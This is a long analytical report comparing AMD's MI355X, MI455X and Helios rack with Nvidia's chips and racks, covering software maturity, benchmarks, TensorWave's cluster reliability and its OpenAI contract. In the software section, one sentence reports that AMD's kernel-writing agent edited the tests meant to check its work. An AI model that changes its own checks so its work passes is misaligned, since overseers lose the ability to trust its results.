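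On 12 November 2026 AMD introduced the MI450X, which has the same computing power and bandwidth as the MI455X but only 288 GB of memory, so it has no memory advantage over Rubin. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, presented it as the cheaper choice for models that fit in its memory, although AMD has published no price. High-bandwidth memory is expensive, and AMD evidently expects some buyers to accept less of it to save money.

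For TensorWave's customers, the comparison depends on which chips they rent. According to Mujtaba in *AMD's Instinct MI355X Snags a $350 Million Customer*, TensorWave had its MI325X cluster online by June 2026 and was still installing MI355Xs. An MI325X has much more memory than an H200 or a B200, and clouds keep such chips in service for years, so many customers will still find a memory advantage, though those comparing an MI355X with a B300 will not.

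### Why many chips must act as one

Memory per chip is also an incomplete measure, because models that span several accelerators depend on the connections between them. Each accelerator typically holds a slice of every layer, does its share of the multiplication, and must combine its results with the others' before the next step starts. In a model built like Llama 3.3, this happens about twice per layer, or about 160 times per token. If the connections are slow, the accelerators are idle much of the time.

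MI355X accelerators run in servers of eight. Within a server, each accelerator can exchange data with the others at 1.07 TB/s, counting both directions, according to AMD. Its connection outside the server runs at about 0.1 TB/s. People do train models on clusters of thousands of MI355Xs, but splitting a single layer across servers means sending its results over links that are ten times slower. In practice, this limits the fast shared memory to the 2.3 TB in one server (8 × 288 GB).

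Nvidia was first to extend fast links beyond a single server, and by the end of 2025 it already sold racks that connected 72 Blackwell chips this way. A rack of 72 B300s has 20.7 TB of memory, nine times the 2.3 TB in a server of MI355Xs. AMD therefore matched Nvidia on memory per chip at that point but was far behind on the memory that one model could use at full speed. The difference matters less for the many models that fit comfortably in 2.3 TB. It matters most for very large mixture-of-experts models with many users, because an operator can spread a model's sub-networks over the whole rack and send each token to the accelerators that hold the ones it needs.

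AMD's Helios rack has 18 trays, each with four MI455Xs and one general-purpose processor, for a total of 72 accelerators and about 31 TB of memory. Twelve switches between the trays each connect directly to every accelerator, so data going from one accelerator to another passes through exactly one switch. Each accelerator can exchange data with the rest at 3.6 TB/s, over three times the MI355X's rate, and the group it can reach at full speed is nine times as large. Links out of the rack run at up to 0.6 TB/s per accelerator.

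AMD claims that Helios produces up to 34 times as much text as the MI355X, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*. One MI455X has only 2.9 times the bandwidth and four times the low-precision arithmetic of an MI355X. Those gains alone can't account for a factor of 34, so the rest would have to come from the faster links, software, or the choice of a task that suits a rack but runs poorly on an eight-chip server.

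### Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also joins 72 accelerators. In the comparison below, the Helios figures come from AMD, and the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, CUDO Compute and Lambda, a cloud company that sells access to the rack. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 72 |
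| Memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,670 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.90 exaflops | 2.52 exaflops |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
| Links inside the rack | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |

The MI455X and Nvidia's Rubin are close except in memory size. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and AMD calculated its claimed advantages from specifications in June 2026, using Nvidia's preliminary numbers. AMD advertises an advantage of "up to 26%" in AI performance per chip. That figure seems to be for 16-bit arithmetic, where the MI455X reaches 5.03 petaflops and the Rubin 4, based on Nvidia's total for a data centre with 40,000 Rubins. In the 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which matter more for inference, the advantage is 15%.

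Nvidia's marketing rates Rubin at 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference, which would put it ahead of the MI455X at 40, and uses the lower figure of 35 for training. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on supercomputer hardware, assumes that the higher figure depends on skipping zeros. CUDO Compute similarly distinguishes the Rubin rack's 2.52 exaflops from an "effective" 3.6. If a customer's model can't skip zeros, AMD's choice of 35 is fairer.

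Helios's extra 10 TB of memory is an advantage, but by the earlier formula, extra memory matters less in a rack than in a pair of chips. The trillion-parameter model takes up only 1.6% of Helios's memory and 2.4% of Vera Rubin's, which leaves nearly all the memory in either rack free for conversations. How much text each rack can produce would then depend mostly on bandwidth, which is almost equal. Helios could still keep about 50% more conversations in memory, which helps with paused agents and very long documents.

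Outsiders doubted the links inside Helios most. AMD sends its accelerator traffic over Ethernet, the ordinary standard for computer networks, while Nvidia uses its own NVLink. Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could hold back performance. AMD replies that its version handles only short-distance memory transfers between accelerators, so it needs much less circuitry than a normal Ethernet connection. The equal totals of 260 TB/s show that the links have enough capacity on paper, but they don't measure how long each small exchange takes, which may matter as much with 160 exchanges per token.

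Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, called AMD "without question competitive" with Nvidia in hardware, from the chip to the rack. That view is reasonable given the specifications, but it was less certain whether AMD could build the racks in quantity.

### Is Helios on time?

AMD had promised volume deployments in the second half of 2026. It launched the MI455X on 23 July and told reporters that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). S&P Global (2026) gave the same schedule in August, though SemiAnalysis had been more doubtful in July.

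AMD says it met the date. Lisa Su, its chief executive, told financial analysts on 3 November that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter.

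That is good evidence that AMD kept to its schedule for first deliveries, since a listed company is unlikely to invent five named customers. It is weaker evidence about volume, because AMD has not disclosed how many racks it shipped, and "first racks" could mean a handful at each customer. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cited Reuters as saying that Meta was testing early systems. SemiAnalysis reported a slow start to production, which is compatible with punctual first shipments. As of early December, AMD is shipping Helios on time but hasn't yet shown that it can ship at scale.

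TensorWave announced on launch day that it had adopted Helios for large-scale inference and training. TensorWave (2026) repeated AMD's specifications but did not say how many racks it had ordered, when they would arrive or where it would put them. On 4 August, AMD (2026) listed TensorWave among the companies deploying Helios, along with much larger buyers and TensorWave's rival Vultr. Su's list of five customers with racks online in November did not include TensorWave, but she presented them as lead customers, not as a complete list.

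A later delivery would not be surprising. AMD describes Helios as a reference design, which means other manufacturers build and sell the finished racks. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro were not due to start shipping theirs until the fourth quarter, and Peddie dates Supermicro's first shipments to early November. If TensorWave buys from one of them, it is unlikely to have had racks running much before then.

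TensorWave will also compete with AMD's biggest customers for supply. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) set out plans for Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455Xs and for OpenAI to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter, with deployments accelerating through 2027. AMD says OpenAI will do this through several partners, so TensorWave may get some of that business. Kovar's report put total planned AMD deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. If all that power went to Helios racks, at 245 kilowatts each, AMD and its partners would have to build about 12,000 of them, or more than 30 a day.

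## How AMD's chips and software perform in tests and in use

AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 have the same 8-bit peak speed and memory bandwidth. But in SemiAnalysis's August 2026 tests, the MI355X came close to Nvidia's chips on one model and trailed them by a factor of more than 20 on another. The chip was the same each time, so most of that difference must come from software.

### From a model to a chip

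Few developers write instructions for an accelerator directly. When someone runs a language model, the work passes through several layers:

1. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, gathers users' requests into batches and manages the key-value cache.
2. A framework, usually PyTorch, describes the model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.
3. A compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip, and often merges several to save trips to memory.
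4. Kernels, which are small programs for single operations, do the calculations. Programmers tune the important ones by hand for each generation of chips.
5. A communication library moves data between accelerators when a model spans more than one.

The lower software layers are CUDA on Nvidia's chips and ROCm on AMD's. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang work with both, so a PyTorch program written on an Nvidia machine will often run unchanged on an AMD one. Its speed depends heavily on the kernels. In one example from Shan and colleagues, rewriting a single multiplication kernel made a whole model about 22% faster on the MI355X.

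Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, nine years before AMD released ROCm. Most researchers have worked on Nvidia's chips ever since, so a new technique usually arrives with CUDA kernels, and someone then has to write and tune the AMD version. Nvidia also has an advantage in testing. Projects such as vLLM automatically test each proposed change and reject it if certain tests fail. AMD wanted at least 90% as many of these blocking tests as CUDA by July 2026, but it missed the target after its managers took machines away from the vLLM team. Until AMD has more of these tests, other people's changes can break its version without anyone noticing. AMD was adding about 8,000 accelerators for its own programmers during 2026, but Shan and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's programmers would still have over ten times as much computing capacity.

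AI is making CUDA's head start less valuable. Shan and colleagues say that coding agents let their team of two or three engineers get new models running on AMD's chips within a day of release, which they could not have done a few months earlier. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware. Most of AMD's kernels are open source, so agents can read and change them. But agents need accelerators to test their code on, which worsens AMD's shortage of machines. AMD also had to stop its kernel-writing agent from editing the tests meant to check its work.

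### Is ROCm "plug-and-play"?

SiliconANGLE reported that Horton calls ROCm "pretty much plug-and-play" and gives TensorWave some of the credit for its improvement. ROCm was not plug-and-play in December 2024, when SemiAnalysis compared the MI300X with Nvidia's chips and found AMD's software broken.

AMD has since started putting its improvements into the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang. Before, customers often needed a special AMD version. AMD also now publishes tested settings for popular models. In June 2026, Nvidia's engineers accepted AMD's code into NIXL, an Nvidia library for moving data between servers, after SemiAnalysis put the two sides in touch.

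Horton is now roughly right about well-known models on one server, but not about new models. In under 30 days, fixes to AMD's software made Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, up to 18 times faster for each user, according to Shan and colleagues. That is impressive, but it also means the earliest users were getting as little as an eighteenth of the speed the same chips could deliver.

Some of the bugs produced wrong answers. In one setup, an error in an AMD kernel made DeepSeek R1 write fluent nonsense, and the model scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. AMD fixed that in June. In July the model still scored about 80% when a server handled 64 requests at once, compared with 94% at other loads, and AMD had declined to prioritize a fix. A customer who doesn't test for accuracy could easily miss this kind of error, which is less obvious than a crash.

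### Training results

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, the best-known public tests of AI hardware. In the training tests, entrants train a given model until it reaches a set quality, and the shortest time wins. Entrants review one another's results. They also choose which tests to enter, so the tests a company skips are informative.

*Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three tests AMD entered in the June 2026 round. One was fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, or adjusting a finished model for a new task. The others were training a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an image generator, FLUX.1, from scratch. Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a summary based partly on the chipmakers' own posts, put the MI355X 5–6% behind the B200 on the main language-model tests. For a customer who pays by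 the hour, slightly lower rent on the MI355X would cancel out that gap.

In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD also reported that the MI355X fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 3.5 times as fast as the MI300X had a year earlier. This doesn't necessarily show that ROCm improved, because the new chip and number format could account for a gain of about 3.8 times by themselves. The older run used 8-bit numbers, for which the MI300X has a peak of 2.6 petaflops, while the newer one used 4-bit numbers, for which the MI355X has a peak of at least 10 petaflops.

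The evidence for large AMD clusters is much thinner. In the same round, Oracle (2026) trained FLUX.1 on 512 MI300Xs in 74.44 minutes, and every run reached the required quality. Oracle called it the largest MLPerf entry on AMD's accelerators. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark* reports that Microsoft used 8,192 Nvidia chips to train Llama 3.1 405B to the test's target in 7.07 minutes, and that CoreWeave used the same number to train the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell Tops Every MLPerf 6.0 Training Benchmark* notes that nobody entered a rival chip in the DeepSeek-V3 test or in another new test, GPT-OSS 20B.

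AMD filled one of those gaps in November. It entered five of the seven tests in the next round, including GPT-OSS 20B, according to the summaries in AMD's *Posts by Nico Holmberg*. Its entries still did not include DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 405B.

MLPerf runs are short, while a real training run can last for weeks. One well-documented example of a large training run on AMD hardware is that of ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters. The AI company Zyphra trained it in 2025 on 1,024 MI300Xs in IBM's cloud and reported scores comparable to those of Qwen3-4B, a respected small model. The MI300X's large memory helps in training a model of this size. Training often takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip has to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters, so 8.3 billion parameters need about 133 GB. That fits on one MI300X but not on an 80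 GB H100, so a developer using MI300Xs can avoid splitting the model across chips.

ZAYA1 shows that a competent team can train a good model entirely on AMD's chips. But it is a small model by current standards, and TensorWave's MI325X cluster has eight times as many accelerators as Zyphra used to train it. A customer who wanted to use the whole cluster for one training run would have little published experience to learn from.

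### Inference on ordinary servers

MLPerf's inference tests measure how many tokens per second a system produces within set limits on delay. In the April 2026 round, clusters of MI355Xs passed a million tokens per second on both Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains*. Nvidia reported 1.05 million on GPT-OSS-120B and 2.49 million on DeepSeek R1. These totals grow with the number of chips, so they are a poor guide to which chip is faster. AMD also cited a result of 108% of the B200's speed, but The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* noted that it came after the deadline and that MLCommons did not verify it.

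AMD emphasized how well its chips scale. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) calculated that eleven MI355X servers running Llama 2 70B each kept 92% of the speed of a server working alone. This is a fairly easy test of scaling because the model takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so every accelerator can hold its own copy and the servers hardly need to communicate. Other companies' MI355X entries came within 3.5% of AMD's own, which is a more useful finding because it suggests that AMD's results don't depend on specially prepared machines.

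AMD did not submit results for DeepSeek R1, the most demanding language model in the April MLPerf round. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that AMD said it would submit them later, and it did so in September. AMD also ran GPT-OSS-120B across 72 MI355Xs.

SemiAnalysis runs its own benchmark, InferenceX, which was called InferenceMAX until *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) renamed it. SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as the software changes and measures cost as well as speed. Larger batches raise total output but slow each user's replies, so InferenceX tests each chip at many loads and plots the results as a curve.

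The cost per million tokens is

hourly cost of the chip ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

In SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X*, one MI355X handles 38,497 tokens per second while each user receives 50 tokens per second, at a cost of $0.011 per million tokens. The total almost certainly includes the tokens the model reads, since each test request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The cost works out to about $1.52 per chip-hour, which is what SemiAnalysis thinks a giant cloud company would pay. At TensorWave's July list price of $2.95 per chip-hour, the same tokens would cost a customer about $0.021 per million.

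### Long sessions with AI agents

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a harder test that SemiAnalysis added in August 2026. The firm recorded 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, removed the private content, and replayed the sessions on different chips with open models. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output. Most of each input repeated earlier parts of the session, so an engine that kept its key-value cache could avoid much of the computation.

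The table gives the main results for the MI355X, which depend on the engine as well as the chip. ATOM is AMD's engine and TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's, while vLLM and SGLang are open source. The GB300 NVL72 is Nvidia's rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips.

| Model (parameters) | Engines compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | SGLang on MI355X, vLLM on B200 | Equal performance per dollar until 21 August, then B200 ahead |
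| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | ATOM on MI355X, vLLM on GB300 NVL72 | MI355X ahead per dollar where requests take 40–60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 (744 billion) | ATOM on MI355X, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM on GB300 NVL72 | MI355X ahead per dollar on part of the range |
| GLM 5.3 (744 billion) | SGLang on both | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | SGLang on both | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
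| MiniMax M3 (432 billion) | Best available | Nvidia far ahead |

The DeepSeek result shows how much the rankings depend on recent software changes. The MI355X matched the B200 until engineers from Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, improved vLLM. The B200 moved ahead within days, with no change to the hardware. Even before that, the B200 running SGLang and the B300 running vLLM were both ahead of the MI355X.

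AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3 in tests with short prompts. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's poor showing in AgentX on its managers, who had rewarded engineers for tuning short requests. They also found a fault in how AMD's software moves the key-value cache. When the cache outgrows the accelerator's memory, the engine can move part of it to the server's ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that until version 7.14, ROCm had no function for copying many pieces at once, so vLLM had to copy them one by one. The best Nvidia setups all moved part of the cache out when they ran more than 20 sessions at a time, but none of the best AMD setups did.

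For GLM 5.3 on SGLang, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* concluded that Nvidia would still be cheaper at 150 tokens per second even if AMD gave its chips away. If AMD's tokens cost five times as much, free chips would close the gap only if chips made up at least 80% of the operator's costs. Power, buildings, networking and staff easily take more than the other 20%. A discount from AMD therefore can't close the gap for TensorWave's customers in a case like this, though better software could.

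ATOM already does much better on the same model, but few companies use it. In July, Shan and colleagues wrote that it could not yet move the cache to ordinary memory or spread a model's sub-networks widely across servers, and Quilici and colleagues knew of only one small business unit, at Alibaba, that used it in production. The ATOM results are therefore good evidence of what the MI355X can do, but only weak evidence of what most customers would get from it today.

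The tests also give some support to the argument that memory matters. Kimi K3 is too big for a server of eight B200s but fits on eight MI355Xs. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and a B200 server for 22 million. At half a byte each, the model's parameters take up 0.8 TB, which leaves 1.5 TB free on the B300s and 0.74 TB on the B200s. The B300 server has 50% more memory in total but should therefore have about twice the space for cache, which is almost exactly what the testers found.

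On this model, the MI355X performed worst relative to the B200 when the server was busiest, which is when extra memory should help most. The MI355X has as much memory as the B300 and should benefit equally, but AMD's software made poor use of that memory, the chip's main advantage.

These are August results, and AMD's software can improve a lot in a few months. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed.

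### One model across many servers

Large inference services increasingly spread one model over many accelerators, and two techniques matter most. The first, disaggregation, uses separate machines for reading the prompt and writing the answer. Reading needs a lot of arithmetic and writing needs a lot of memory bandwidth, so each slows the other down when they share a chip. The machine that reads the prompt then has to send its key-value cache to the one that writes the answer. For DeepSeek R1, Shan and colleagues estimate that this cache is 290 megabytes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. AMD's engineers have moved data between two MI355X servers at 341 gigabits per second, and at that rate the transfer takes about 7 milliseconds. That is fast enough, at least for one request at a time, and the main difficulty is coordinating thousands of requests.

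The other technique is wide expert parallelism, which spreads a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks, or experts, over more chips. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in a layer, so each chip holds 32 of them when the model is spread over eight chips, but only four when it is spread over 64. This frees memory for conversations and lets each chip read fewer parameters per step. Nvidia says the technique raises output per chip by up to 2.28 times on its racks.

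Developers have been able to combine the two techniques on Nvidia's chips since early 2024. AMD's first public setup for doing so came out in January 2026. A month later, *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) judged that the MI355X performed well with one improvement at a time, sometimes slightly beating the B200, but poorly when operators combined several. AMD has since made some combinations work, but Shan and colleagues found that success still depended on the model and server layout. In AgentX, splitting DeepSeek V4 Pro between two MI355X servers improved performance only slightly at high loads and worsened it when users wanted quick replies.

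Nvidia's racks have a further advantage because all 72 chips share fast links. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, which used data from December 2025, found that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 could produce tokens at as little as a fifteenth of the cost of other systems, although each chip cost nearly twice as much per hour. This implies that each chip produced almost 30 times as many tokens per hour. The result is a best case, for a reasoning model with fast replies, and it predates AMD's first combined setup.

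In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD objected to such comparisons, arguing that the MI355X often matches or beats a GB300 rack if both run in the same mode. Comparing them that way is useful for judging the chips. But customers will use whatever mode is cheapest on each system, and if Nvidia's racks can use one that AMD's servers can't, customers will count that in Nvidia's favour.

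On MiniMax M3, ordinary servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips beat Nvidia's racks on cost, partly because nobody had tuned the rack software for that model.

Helios should remove AMD's hardware disadvantage here, but its software was immature when AMD launched it in July. PyTorch's support for the MI455X depended on an unreleased version of ROCm, and wide expert parallelism did not work in any of the engines that Shan and colleagues examined. Several large customers had racks running by November, so the basics evidently work. SemiAnalysis planned to test Helios on AgentX before the end of 2026. Nvidia is already using the benchmark to advertise its next rack, Vera Rubin, which it says produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. That speed favors Vera Rubin in the comparison because the GB300 rack can serve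 very few users that fast.

### Which work suits AMD's chips

The evidence for AMD is strongest in fine-tuning and in running established models on single servers, especially with short prompts. AMD performs close to Nvidia on these tasks, so a modest discount could make it the cheaper choice. AMD is also promising for very large models that barely fit on Nvidia's servers, if the customer is willing to use ATOM.

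AMD looks weak for long agent sessions on open-source engines, especially when users want fast replies. This is a serious problem for a cloud company betting on inference, because Quilici and colleagues say agents now account for most of the traffic. There is too little public evidence to judge how well AMD performs in training the largest models.

The type of customer probably matters as much as the type of work. Tuning a model for AMD's chips costs about the same whether it runs on eight accelerators or 80,000. A leading AI developer that runs a few models on a huge scale can afford the engineers, and can write its own kernels where AMD's are poor. A small company that tries a new model every month would often be using AMD's software where it performs worst. On this evidence, TensorWave should find it easier to satisfy a few very large customers than many small ones, although Horton has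 spoken of serving enterprises.

### Keeping a large cluster running

Benchmarks are run on working machines, but in a large cluster something is usually broken. If an accelerator fails once every five years on average, or every 43,800 hours, a cluster of 8,192 has a failure about every five hours. This is a minor problem for inference, because other servers can take over the requests. A training run normally stops when one of its accelerators fails, then restarts from the last saved checkpoint.

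Horton told SiliconANGLE in July 2026 that customers should not have to think about infrastructure. TensorWave fell well short of that in 2025, when Nanos and colleagues tested its platform and called it "largely unstable". They had seven interruptions in two months, or one every eight or nine days, so a training run of several weeks would likely be interrupted a few times. Some of the interruptions were for planned maintenance on storage and network equipment, which a more experienced operator can often do without stopping customers' work.

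The reviewers also had trouble getting started because they needed administrator rights to run basic commands and the login server lacked standard tools such as text editors. TensorWave added the tools within hours and later fixed several access problems. The scheduler also ignored the layout of the network. A good scheduler puts the parts of a job on servers that are close together on the network, so that their data passes through fewer switches. Nanos and colleagues concluded that TensorWave lacked experience running shared clusters of this size.

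The Silver rating could lose TensorWave business. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* explains that some customers will not consider a Silver provider even at an attractive price. But SemiAnalysis has since published a new edition, and most of the faults were ones a company can fix with practice and better staff.

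## Who rents from TensorWave, and the OpenAI contract

TensorWave's June 2026 announcement named two customers, Fireworks AI and Luma AI. TensorWave said they use its machines for "large-scale generative AI workloads and production inference systems", without specifying which company does what. Fireworks AI runs openly available models for other companies, so it presumably uses the machines for inference. Luma AI makes models that generate video, and could be training them there, running them, or both.

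TensorWave has not disclosed how many accelerators either company rents, for how long or at what price. The two companies might be using a large part of its clusters or trying out a few servers.

Jeff Tatarchuk described TensorWave's customers more generally to theCUBE. He said the company has focused on "neo labs", his term for young companies that develop their own AI models and have engineers who can start work without much help. Large ordinary companies were only "AI curious" at first, he said, but are now more willing to rent machines of their own. The June announcement focuses mostly on enterprises, but Tatarchuk's account is probably the better guide to who was paying at the time, because he was answering a direct question about typical customers. It also fits the test results, since a company with its own engineers can work around the gaps in AMD's software.

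Tatarchuk said that AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta had changed the market. He said customers who had doubted AMD were now "banging down the door" and would take up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators if TensorWave had powered sites ready. He named no customers and has an interest in claiming strong demand. But the effect is plausible, because a small lab that worries about AMD's software can expect OpenAI and Meta to get much of it fixed.

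The last revenue figures date from May 2025. The Next Platform gave a run rate of $5 million for 2024, and TensorWave expected to pass $100 million by the end of 2025. It does not seem to have said whether it did. By mid-2026 that target looks low for a company of its size. At $2 an hour and with 70% of the hours rented, the 30,000 accelerators that SiliconANGLE reported in June would bring in

30,000 × 8,760 × 0.7 × $2 ≈ $370 million a year.

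Annual revenue of $100 million from 30,000 accelerators would average only 38 cents an hour for each one. Either revenue had far exceeded the target, or many of the accelerators were idle or not yet installed.

### The contract of 16 November 2026

On 16 November TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years. TensorWave will use MI455X accelerators in Helios racks linked by Ethernet, at several sites in the United States that serve only OpenAI. Dina reported that TensorWave expects to bring the first capacity online in the first half of 2027 and to finish by early 2028. The companies did not disclose the contract's value, the sites or the number of chips.

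The 457 megawatts are IT capacity, according to 每经网's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The sites will therefore need more than that from the grid.

The contract is for 13 times the 35 megawatts TensorWave had installed when it made the announcement. Nexithon Technologies reports that TensorWave has 225 employees and expects to have more than 1,000 by the end of 2027.

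### Is it part of OpenAI's six gigawatts?

OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several generations. The first gigawatt was to use the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, with deployment starting in the second half of 2026. TensorWave's 457 megawatts are 7.6% of the full 6 gigawatts and nearly 46% of the first gigawatt.

The contract very probably counts toward the 6-gigawatt total, although the parties have not said so explicitly, as Nexithon Technologies points out. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, said the agreement would "advance our previously announced partnership with AMD". Piotr Tomasik put TensorWave's share at about 8% of the programme, which would be an odd figure to quote for capacity outside it. In July, AMD said that OpenAI would bring Helios online through "multiple deployment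 partners" as the first phase of the 6 gigawatts. TensorWave is the first neocloud that the companies have publicly named as one of these partners.

The 7.6% is uncertain because the 2025 announcement doesn't specify whether the 6 gigawatts are IT load alone or include cooling and power losses. If they include both, and these add a quarter to the IT load, the comparable figure for TensorWave's sites would be about 570 megawatts, or 9.5% of the 6 gigawatts.

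As Nexithon Technologies also notes, TensorWave will start later than the first gigawatt was supposed to, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's plan has slipped. The 2025 agreement set a date for starting the first gigawatt but not for finishing it, and Lisa Su said in early November that OpenAI already had its first Helios racks online. OpenAI therefore started on time with other operators, and TensorWave's capacity is part of the acceleration in deployments that AMD expects in 2027. If OpenAI needs TensorWave's whole share to complete the first gigawatt, it won't finish until early 2028, which would also delay the first AMD shares it earns by deploying the chips. It may well finish sooner through other partners.

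### How many chips, and how much money

The number of chips depends mainly on how much power a Helios rack uses. At AlgeriaTech's figure of nearly 245 kilowatts for a rack of 72 accelerators, the contract covers

- 457,000 kilowatts ÷ 245 ≈ 1,865 racks
- 1,865 × 72 ≈ 134,000 accelerators.

The figure for power per rack could easily be wrong. At 200 kilowatts per rack, the site would hold about 165,000 accelerators, and at 300 kilowatts, about 110,000. Storage, other servers and the network between racks also use some of the IT power. If they take 10%, the middle estimate falls to about 121,000. An MI455X alone is thought to draw more than 2 kilowatts, so the 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator at TensorWave's existing sites would give a count that is certainly too high, 326,000.

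TensorWave's earlier plans provide a rough check on the power per accelerator assumed here. It had leased a site in Texas, in a deal that has since ended, with 222 megawatts of total power for "tens of thousands" of next-generation Instinct chips, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026). If a fifth of that power went to cooling and losses, the rest would run about 52,000 accelerators at the assumed rate. That is consistent with "tens of thousands", but the phrase is vague enough to fit racks with a wide range of power needs.

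The same estimate gives some idea of the contract's value. If OpenAI rents 134,000 accelerators for six years each, every dollar of the hourly price is worth

134,000 × 8,760 × 6 × $1 ≈ $7 billion.

TensorWave has published no price for the MI455X. At the $2.95 an hour it listed in July for the older MI355X, the contract would total about $21 billion. OpenAI is surely paying much less than list price for an order this large, but the MI455X is far more powerful, so the total could be higher or lower. Even at $1 an hour, OpenAI would pay nearly $1.2 billion a year, more than ten times the run rate TensorWave was aiming for at the end of 2025.

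### How good is the contract as evidence of demand?

Before November, investors had to take TensorWave's word that very large customers wanted its service. Now OpenAI, one of the world's biggest buyers of computing power, has signed up for six years. OpenAI knows the hardware well, since AMD said in July that it had had access to Helios systems for several months and that engineers from both companies were working on them together. It also had other operators to choose from, because Oracle, Microsoft and Vultr are deploying Helios too. SemiAnalysis found TensorWave's platform unstable in 2025, so OpenAI presumably either checked that it had improved or wanted the capacity badly enough to take the risk.

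OpenAI's contract with TensorWave is better evidence of demand for TensorWave than of demand for AMD's chips. OpenAI had already committed to AMD in October 2025, in an agreement that included rights to AMD's shares. If the TensorWave contract carries out part of that agreement, treating both as signs of demand for AMD would count the same demand twice.

OpenAI also buys computing power from many other suppliers. In January 2026 it agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts over three years from the chipmaker Cerebras, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It is also leasing a campus in Ohio that will run on Nvidia's chips. These deals are stronger evidence that computing power is scarce than that customers prefer AMD.

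Smaller companies can't infer much from OpenAI's choice. OpenAI's engineers write their own kernels in Triton and Gluon, programming languages that OpenAI developed, and work with AMD on the underlying compiler. OpenAI can therefore avoid much of the software that gave testers trouble. AMD says the improvements from this work also reach the tools other developers use, which would help TensorWave's smaller customers in time.

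AMD's financial ties to both TensorWave and OpenAI make these deals harder to interpret. Fireworks AI and Luma AI also have development agreements with AMD, so all three customers that TensorWave named in its major 2026 announcements have ties to its supplier. There is no public sign that AMD steered OpenAI to TensorWave, though it had good reason to. A large contract with a customer that has no ties to AMD would be much stronger evidence.

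### Renting for six years instead of by the hour

A customer who rents by the hour can take one server today and return it tomorrow. The cloud company bears the risk that nobody will rent the server next, so it charges more per hour. It usually puts many customers on the same network and storage, where one customer's heavy job can slow down another's.

OpenAI will have the sites to itself. Nexithon Technologies notes that a single tenant avoids interference from other customers and can specify the racks, network and cooling it wants. But it has to wait for construction and depends on the operator to finish on time. Contracts of this kind often include a take-or-pay clause, which obliges the customer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. OpenAI's contract may well have one, but the terms are not public.

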